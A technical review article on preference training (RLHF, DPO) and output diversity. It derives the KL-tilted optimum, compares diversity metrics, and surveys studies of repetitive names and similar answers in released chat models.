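# Does the loss of output diversity after RLHF and DPO match the tilted-distribution formula?

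## Preference training and the measurement of output diversity

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people like its answers better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text. One side effect that users notice is that a chat model given the same request many times tends to return variations on one answer. The model it was trained from does this much less. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew sixteen stories per writing prompt from several versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Stories from the version without any post-training were about as varied as 6.9 completely dissimilar texts, compared with about 2.6 for the finished chat version.

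In theory, preference training should narrow a model's outputs somewhat. At the optimum of the standard training objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It is less clear whether real models lose as much variety as this formula predicts, and whether they lose it for that reason. The narrowing could come from the imitation training that precedes preference training, from raters who prefer familiar text, or from an optimizer that misses the optimum. Telling these causes apart requires understanding the training steps and what a diversity score measures, and the second is harder.

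### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, about six trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, usually written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Diversity measures are meant to summarize this distribution over whole answers.

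Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers, raising their likelihood. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries. The SFT model usually becomes the fixed reference model against which drift is measured in the next stage of training.

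Comparing two answers often takes a person less time than writing a good one. Raters therefore see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to the picks. Kirk and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons of summaries. They built their reward model from the base model, adding an output that produces a single number. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

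P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect. The size of the gaps matters because the next step weighs rewards against a penalty.

Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability toward those that score well. Researchers call the model in training the policy, π. Without a brake, the policy would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, π₀. Training by human feedback in this form (RLHF) has the objective

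maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's answers to them. The KL divergence is the average, again over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). Kirk and colleagues set beta to 0.05 and optimized with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the purpose.

Because that average is taken over the policy's outputs, the penalty is heavy when the policy produces text that is unlikely under the reference model, and light when it only drops answers. Suppose a policy keeps a tenth of the reference model's probability mass, with the proportions inside that tenth unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 10, about 2.3. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.12 units of reward, which a small improvement in average score would offset.

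Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It replaces r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) and fits the policy to the raters' pairs. This substitution relies on the form of the objective's optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes DPO as directly fitting a policy within the class that the optimum defines. Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, in which they draw N answers from the SFT model and keep the one with the highest reward.

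Current pipelines combine these methods. Olmo 3's chat versions go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where the rewards are for verifiable results such as a correct final answer or a passed test. The KL-penalized objective describes only the DPO stage.

### Measures of wording

The simplest lexical measure, distinct-n, counts the different n-grams (runs of n words) in a set of answers and divides by the total number. Longer texts score lower for a dull reason: every writer reuses common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, sampled texts of different lengths from one fixed word distribution and saw the score fall sharply with length. Their replacement, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the number that C random draws from a vocabulary of size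 V would produce:

EAD = N / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

On responses from ten dialogue methods, EAD tracked human diversity ratings more closely than plain distinct-n did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 against 0.42 on one of two datasets. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD length-independent. This is a stronger claim than Liu and colleagues made, since they still saw EAD decline with length on Twitter text. The adjustment also has little effect on small sets. Sixteen forty-word answers to one prompt give C = 640. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, the expected count is about 633, so EAD differs from plain distinct-n by 1% and keeps most of its length bias. Liu and colleagues ran their length test on sets of 2,000 sentences, where the adjustment is much larger.

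Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced with the benchmarking platform *Texygen* (2018), measures how much answers share phrases. BLEU scores the n-gram overlap between a translation and a reference translation. Self-BLEU is the mean of the BLEU scores of each answer against the others, so a lower value means more diversity.

### Measures of meaning

A sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The common measure of semantic diversity is one minus the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings, over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way. Papers often label this measure SBERT, after the encoder Sentence-BERT.

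This score rises more slowly as the number of groups grows. If the answers fall into m equal groups, identical within each group and completely dissimilar across groups, the average dissimilarity over a large set is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. A seemingly small drop from 0.875 to 0.75 therefore means that half the groups have disappeared. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding measures on data in which they separately varied the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes and the distance between them. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21, performed worse than several alternatives on all three.

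Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid the flattening by reporting an effective number of answers. They arrange the pairwise similarities of n answers in a matrix K, find the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, and compute

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 when all n answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common, and doubling the number of separate groups doubles it. Most studies of language models build the similarity matrix K from the same embedding cosines that SBERT diversity uses, so, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

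*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) measures logical agreement between answers. For every ordered pair, a classifier predicts whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A contradiction counts +1, an entailment −1 and a neutral pair 0, and the sum is the NLI diversity. Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities and rescale the score so that 0 means mutual entailment, 1 means neutrality and anything higher means net contradiction. Such classifiers are trained on single sentences, so they are less reliable on long answers.

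These measures differ in how well they detect variation in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had crowd workers write sets of answers with either varied or uniform content, using varied wording in both cases. On the dialogue sets, the rank correlation with the instruction the workers had received was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for Sentence-BERT and 0.62 for Stasaski and Hearst's best NLI variant, about level with human judges at 0.63. When a model wrote the answers at different sampling temperatures, the order reversed, and the correlation with temperature was 0.89 for distinct-n, 0.80 for Sentence-BERT and 0.44 for that NLI variant. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes form rather than content.

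Entropy, H = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), and collision probability, Σ π(y|x)², are computed from the distribution itself. Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to one prompt coincide. Both convert into an effective number of answers, exp(H) for entropy and one over the collision probability, but entropy gives rare answers more weight. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over a hundred others, the effective number is 2.2 by entropy and 1.2 by collision probability. Skobelev and colleagues generalize collision probability by replacing exact coincidence with a similarity between 0 and 1, such as membership in the same cluster of meanings. Entropy and collision probability are the natural measures for testing a formula about probabilities, because the others depend on an encoder or classifier as well as on the model under study.

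### A worked example

In one of Tevet and Berant's prompts, a latecomer asks what happened in the first twenty minutes. One set of five worker-written answers consists of "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Blah, you didn't miss anything", "Not anything that important" and "Very little, it was uneventful". They give the same content in almost entirely different phrases. Together they contain twenty words, sixteen of them different. For illustration, the embedding rows below use an assumed cosine of 0.8 between each pair of answers.

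| Measure | Score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| EAD, single words | 0.80 | 0 to 1 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.93 | 0 to 1 |
| Effective number, exact match | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Effective number, same meaning | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| One minus mean cosine | 0.2 | 0 to 1 for similarities that are not negative |
| Vendi score, cosine | 1.9 | 1 to 5 |
| One over mean similarity, cosine | 1.2 | 1 to 5 |

The last two rows use identical similarities but disagree because the Vendi score gives more weight to small differences. Effective numbers from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same formula. Tevet and Berant's contrasting set for the same question includes the contradictory answers "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". Its content varies far more, but its single-word score is 0.88, barely above 0.80.

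### One prompt or many

Kirk and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured per-input diversity by scoring each prompt's set of sixteen answers and averaging the scores over prompts. They measured across-input diversity by pooling one answer from each prompt and scoring the pool.

Per-input diversity and across-input diversity can differ. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, but different answers to different questions, has no per-input diversity and may have plenty across inputs. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes the reverse case, that varied responses to each prompt do not guarantee variety over a whole test set. The training objective applies prompt by prompt, so its optimum directly predicts per-input diversity. Across-input diversity also depends on whether the reward model favors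 the same style for every prompt.

### What distorts the scores

Answer length is the most persistent confound, since RLHF models tend to write longer answers. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared news summaries from six models, whose average length ranged from 55 to 133 words. Scores that divide distinct words by total words correlated strongly with length, pairwise similarity scores moderately, and self-BLEU only weakly. Cutting all texts to the same length is a crude remedy that limits the comparison of long answers to their openings. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts from rewritten articles, drops texts under 100 words and cuts the others to exactly 100.

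Sampling temperature changes diversity without any training. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes, so temperatures below 1 concentrate the output on likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. Their settings lowered the base model's EAD by 18%, its SBERT diversity by 11% and its NLI diversity by 3% compared with the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1. Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1. Samples come from the distribution that the training objective applies to only if the temperature is 1 and there is no cutoff on unlikely tokens.

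The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples, so sixteen answers can score at most 16. An answer with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing among those sixteen. The error in estimating the entropy behind the Vendi score shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the samples halves the error.

Finally, errors raise measured diversity. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, the Olmo 3 base model had an SBERT diversity of 0.411 over all its outputs and 0.123 over the correct ones. The second figure covers only problems with at least two correct programs, which tend to be easier, but much of the apparent variety clearly came from failed programs. Stories and opinions have no such tests, and human judges struggle to rate diversity separately from quality. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, people gave varied sets low diversity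 ratings when the writing was poor.

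## What the tilted-distribution formula predicts

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. Given the reference model, the rewards and beta, this solution determines how probable each answer should be after training, and therefore how much diversity should remain.

### The optimum of the training objective

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. As a sum over answers, the objective is

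J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the quantity in square brackets summed to 1 over all answers. It generally does not, so call its sum Z and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

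and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π* is the single best policy. Researchers call it the tilted distribution, or the Gibbs form. The derivation assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that training can reach any distribution over answers. An answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*.

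The last equation also shows that a policy π falls short of the optimal objective value by β · KL(π ‖ π*). Like the penalty for leaving the reference model, this shortfall is small when a policy drops answers. A policy that keeps only a tenth of the tilted distribution's probability mass, in the right proportions, loses just 0.12 reward units at a beta of 0.05. A policy can therefore be far less diverse than the formula predicts and still score close to the optimum on its training objective.

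The result is older than language models. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), while *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points to relative-entropy policy search and the literature that treats reinforcement learning as inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the language-model version in Bayesian terms, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reverses the argument, deriving the objective from the inference problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) works through the algebra line by line for models that act over many steps.

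In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all those that earn at least a given average reward. The solution is also a tilted distribution, so a tilted distribution departs from the reference model no more than its reward requires. It is not necessarily the most diverse policy that earns that reward.

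DPO depends on the same equation, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the β log Z terms cancel and leave the log-ratios that DPO fits. If DPO's implied reward equals the reward model's, and both methods use the same β and reference model, then RLHF and DPO have the same optimum.

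### The odds between two answers

Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes Z, which nobody can compute for real text. The logarithm of the ratio is

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory of diversity loss on this equation. When the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the formula depends only on the reward gap and beta, and it grows exponentially with the gap. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the better answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely. At Kirk and colleagues' beta of 0.05, the same gap makes it only 7.4 times as likely.

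The formula's predictions depend on the scale of the reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the formula predicts that the ratio of their probabilities after training is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With a beta of 1, the trained model produces the two answers in the same proportion as raters choose them. With a beta of 0.05, the power is 20, so an answer that wins 55% of its comparisons against the other becomes 55 times as likely, and one that wins 73% becomes more than 400 million times as likely. A small beta can therefore turn mild preferences into near-certainties even when the raters are unbiased and the optimizer works correctly.

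When two answers have equal rewards, the reward term vanishes and their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a weaker penalty never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common one, though it also gives the common answer no further advantage. The paper's informal definition of a multimodal target requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability, so a target can fail to meet it by inheriting the reference model's imbalance. So when rewards are equal, the "mode collapse" in the paper's title need not mean that good answers are less diverse than under the reference model.

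Verifiable rewards are the cleanest case. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the reference model is correct with probability p. Dymetman shows that the tilted distribution is correct with probability

μ = p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

and that the correct answers keep their reference proportions. To be right 90% of the time, a model that starts at 10% needs a beta of about 0.23, and a model that starts at 50% needs twice that. A single beta therefore changes hard and easy prompts by different amounts. Total diversity can still fall a good deal, because wrong answers disappear. Much of the Olmo 3 base model's variety on HumanEval came from failed programs, and a perfect tilt would remove that variety without losing a single correct approach.

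If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two terms can cancel. Two answers become equally likely at

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂))

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two answers. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. Under the formula, they are equally likely when beta is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The first is more likely at higher beta, and the second at lower beta. When the researchers trained a distribution over 100 tokens to check this, the preference switched between beta values of 0.15 and 0.10. Their modified reward, MARA, uses the same condition to make good answers equally likely.

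Semantic measures count groups of answers that share a meaning, and the formula extends to these groups. A group's new probability is its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over its members, divided by Z. The exponential gives extra weight to the members with the highest rewards. Suppose the reference model divides its answers equally between two meanings. Every phrasing of the first gets a reward of 0.5, while half the phrasings of the second get 0 and half get 1. The average rewards are equal, but the second meaning's share rises to 53% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 0.1. So a reward model can reduce the diversity of meaning just by scoring wording inconsistently.

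### Reward, divergence and entropy as beta falls

The effect of β on the whole distribution is easier to follow using λ = 1/β, where λ = 0 gives the reference model and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. As λ rises, each answer's probability changes at a rate of π*(y) times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The average of any fixed quantity f(y) therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, Cov(f, r).

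Setting f = r gives the change in average reward. For the KL divergence, write KL(π* ‖ π₀) = λE[r] − log Z and use the fact that the derivative of log Z is E[r]. For entropy, write H = −E[log π₀] − KL. The results are

d E[r] / dλ = Var(r)

d KL(π* ‖ π₀) / dλ = λ Var(r)

d H / dλ = −Cov(log π₀, r) − λ Var(r)

where all averages are taken under the tilted distribution at the current λ. These are standard facts about exponential families, the class of distributions to which the tilt belongs.

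A variance cannot be negative, so average reward and KL divergence both rise as beta falls, unless all the answers the model can give have the same reward. Dymetman shows that the divergence also has an upper limit, which it approaches as beta falls toward zero. The limit is −log of the reference probability of the top-reward answers. If those answers made up a tenth of the reference model's output, the KL divergence could not exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms).

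Entropy can fall or rise because of the covariance term. If the reward tends to favor answers that the reference model already finds likely, both terms are negative and entropy falls. We would expect this if raters have a typicality bias. If the reward favors unlikely answers, the covariance is negative and entropy can rise at first. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore a poor proxy for lost diversity, because a model can move far from its reference and become more varied.

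The first two identities may also help explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. Bai and colleagues observed in 2022 that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the variance of the reward stays near some constant σ² as λ grows, the gain in average reward is λσ² and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so the gain is σ√(2 · KL), which matches the observed square-root relationship. The match is only suggestive, because the identities compare optima at different betas, whereas Bai and colleagues followed models through training.

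The second identity also limits the divergence when beta is large. A quantity confined to an interval of width R has a variance of at most R²/4. Integrating λR²/4 from 0 to 1/β gives

KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≤ (R/β)² / 8

where R is the range of the rewards, the highest minus the lowest. Research on data privacy has the same bound, because a standard privacy method picks its output with a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, also give a tighter version. With a = R/β, it is

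KL ≤ a/(eᵃ − 1) − 1 − log(a/(eᵃ − 1))

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about bounded random variables, to derive the simpler bound for tilted distributions in a control problem.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 1, the simple bound is 0.125 nats and the tighter one is 0.123. By Pinsker's inequality, no set of answers can then gain or lose more than 25 percentage points of probability. With a beta of 0.05, the bounds are 50 and 16 nats, which would allow almost any degree of narrowing. The bounds therefore guarantee that a strong penalty preserves the reference distribution, but they are little help in predicting the effect of a weak one.

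### Two worked examples

In the first example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four answers, A to D. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0. The effective number of answers in the table is the exponential of the entropy.

| | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.87 | 0 | 3.60 |
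| Beta 1 | 0.448 | 0.304 | 0.136 | 0.112 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.45 |
| Beta 0.1 | 0.654 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.45 |
| Beta 0.01 | 0.800 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.65 |

At a beta of 1, the distribution barely changes from the reference. At 0.1, the poor answer C has almost no probability, but B, which is only slightly worse than the best, still has a substantial share. Lowering beta to 0.01 removes B as well, which raises the average reward by just 0.02 but cuts the effective number of answers from 2.45 to 1.65. A and D have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 4 to 1 throughout. The KL divergence ends close to its ceiling, −log 0.5, because A and D together had half the reference probability.

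An even split between A and D would also earn an average reward of 1.0, and its effective number would be 2, compared with 1.65 for the 4-to-1 split. The 4-to-1 split scores higher on the objective because it is closer to the reference model. Here the KL penalty, which people often describe as protecting diversity, keeps the probabilities of the good answers uneven.

In the second example, the reference model gives a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1.

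| | Bad answer | Good answer | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| Beta 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Beta 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.96 | 0.22 | 1.25 |

Training first makes the output more varied by moving probability from the common answer to the rare one. Entropy peaks when the two answers are equally likely, at a beta of 1/log 9 (about 0.46), and falls as beta decreases further. The KL divergence from the reference model rises throughout. Someone who compared only the reference model with a model trained at a beta of 1 would conclude that preference training increases diversity.

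These examples help explain why researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective is designed to collapse. Answer B does remain possible even at a beta of 0.01, but it would turn up only about once in 37,000 samples, so a diversity measurement based on sixteen samples per prompt would almost always miss it. Korbak and colleagues also credit the KL penalty with preserving diversity, but they compare it with training that has no penalty. How much diversity remains in practice depends on how large the reward differences are relative to beta.

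### Mode-seeking and the direction of the KL divergence

A common explanation for lost diversity is that RLHF minimizes a "reverse" KL divergence, and that reverse KL is "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of a distribution). The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), averages over the policy's answers, so, like the KL penalty, it only lightly penalizes the policy for omitting some of the target's answers. The forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's answers and penalizes omissions heavily.

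The textbook illustration of reverse and forward KL fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Under reverse KL the curve settles on one peak, and under forward KL it spreads across both peaks and the gap between them. This difference arises only because a single bell curve is too simple to match the target. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the target and positive otherwise, so a model that can represent the target has the same best solution under either. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a distribution that had a separate probability for each outcome, and reverse KL recovered both peaks. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) ran a similar test in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They trained a policy over 100 actions with two separate rewarded regions, and it kept both regions at every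 positive beta they tried.

For such a model, any narrowing at the optimum must already be in the target. The published version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), makes the point that the penalty has two roles: it helps to set the shape of the target, and it determines which divergence training implicitly minimizes. Changing the penalty to forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), therefore changes the target as well. The optimum becomes

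π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the second worked example, at a beta of 0.2, this target would keep the bad answer at 18% instead of 6%. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference ratio, and a small beta still concentrates the output on the highest rewards.

Mode-seeking matters again when the model cannot represent the target. Dymetman tested a small example with three-token sequences and a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token could depend only on the middle token, so it could not learn the rule in general. The reference model restricted to correct sequences has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, or about seven effective answers. With λ at 10, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on one sequence, which repeats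 the same token three times. Other policies with the same limitation came much closer to the target but produced more errors, which the objective penalizes most heavily when beta is small.

In this experiment, even a policy that could represent the target exactly collapsed when Dymetman trained it from the reference model with a very small beta. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate beta greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the collapse came from the path the optimizer took. A language model is far more flexible than the three-token policy, but Dymetman cites proofs that some simple filters produce targets that no standard language model can match. Experiments are needed to determine whether this matters for ordinary preference rewards. If it does, the resulting loss of diversity adds to the loss caused by the tilt.

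### Testable predictions

The formula makes five testable predictions about repeated answers to one prompt, sampled at temperature 1 from a model that has reached its optimum.

1. **Only the ratio of reward to beta matters.** Doubling every reward and doubling beta leaves the policy unchanged, and with it every diversity score. A beta from one paper therefore cannot be compared with a beta from another unless the reward scales are known.
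2. **A large beta restores the reference model's diversity.** The KL divergence must shrink at least as fast as (R/β)²/8. If a model trained with a very strong penalty is still much less varied than the base model, the loss happened before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning.
3. **Answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratios.** This holds at every positive beta. If one of two equally correct answers crowds out the other during training, something besides the tilt is at work, and GX-Chen and colleagues' two-answer experiment provides a direct test.
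4. **RLHF and DPO share an optimum, given the same reward.** The reference model and beta must also be the same. A difference in diversity between the two methods then has to come from the rewards they learn or from how closely each approaches its optimum.
5. **At a beta of exactly zero, any distribution over the top-reward answers is optimal.** In the first worked example, a 4-to-1 split between A and D, an even split and A alone would all score the same. As beta shrinks toward zero the optimum approaches the 4-to-1 split, but with no penalty at all the formula no longer selects one. The diversity of a model trained that way, as in Olmo 3's final stage, depends on its starting point and its optimizer.

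## Diversity measured in released chat models

Outsiders can sample a released chat model but rarely know its beta or reward model. Studies therefore compare released models with their base models, with one another, or with human writing. These comparisons cannot test the formula's predictions directly, but they show how much diversity is lost in models that people use, and which kinds.

### Names and stock phrases in fiction

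The narrowing is easiest to see in short stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Olmo 7B Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They sent each model five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of the same eleven words appears in 88.3% of the stories. The word "lighthouse" is in 51% of them, "keeper" in 48% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Two randomly chosen Claude stories therefore share a title at least 31% of the time, so the effective number of titles, which is the inverse of that probability, is at most 3.2.

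Hamilton and Mimno compared how often these words occur, per million words, in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the data used to train Olmo 3:

| Word | Generated stories | Novels, 2007–2021 | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
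| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

Part of the gap comes from the comparison, because the novelists were not all answering the same short request. Nobody knows how often people would write about lighthouses if they were all given that request. Hamilton and Mimno also did not give their requests to a base model, so their figures can't be used to measure how much of the concentration post-training added.

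Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contain one of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment pushes models toward inoffensive stories, because many of the other stories in the data contain adult content or copyrighted characters. However, they counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would not push the model toward lighthouses.

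Character names are a convenient test of diversity because they are easy to count in any language. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated stories with 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given images or words. Without special instructions about names, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model chose evenly from about 14 names. The rate was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, equivalent to about 26 names, and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, equivalent to about five. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not reduce the repetition.

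These favorites mostly differ from the names that parents choose. In three of the four languages, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common in the national or local birth records. The exception was French, where Leo led both lists, but it was given to 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of newborns.

A model can retain many names that ordinary sampling seldom produces. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model to avoid its 20 favorite names, the collision rate fell to about 1.6%, though new favorites emerged and the share of English names found in official records dropped from 52% to 20%. Collisions fell by 89% under a different procedure, in which the model wrote the story with placeholders, proposed several sets of names with a probability for each, and left the choice to a random draw.

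Names are one form of what users call "slop". Mozo Quesada and colleagues follow Paech and colleagues in defining slop as wording that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text. Other examples are sensory clichés, intensifiers such as "profoundly", and the construction "It's not X, it's Y". Word counts miss repetition in sentence structure. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024), includes it by comparing models with human writing on syntax as well as vocabulary and meaning.

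### Similar ideas within and between models

Stories with different names can still have the same plot, so other researchers have tried to measure variety in meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 chat models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step. The samples therefore somewhat understate the diversity of the models' full distributions.

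In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Similarity between answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

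The tilted-distribution formula does not by itself make different companies' models agree, because each model has its own reference distribution and reward. Agreement suggests that these are similar across models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and training on text written by other models as possible reasons, but leave the cause open.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two sensible answers to the same request will always be more similar than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline, using answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' wider collection. They paired answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity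 of these pairs was 0.72 when a clustering algorithm separated the ideas and 0.70 when a language model labeled them.

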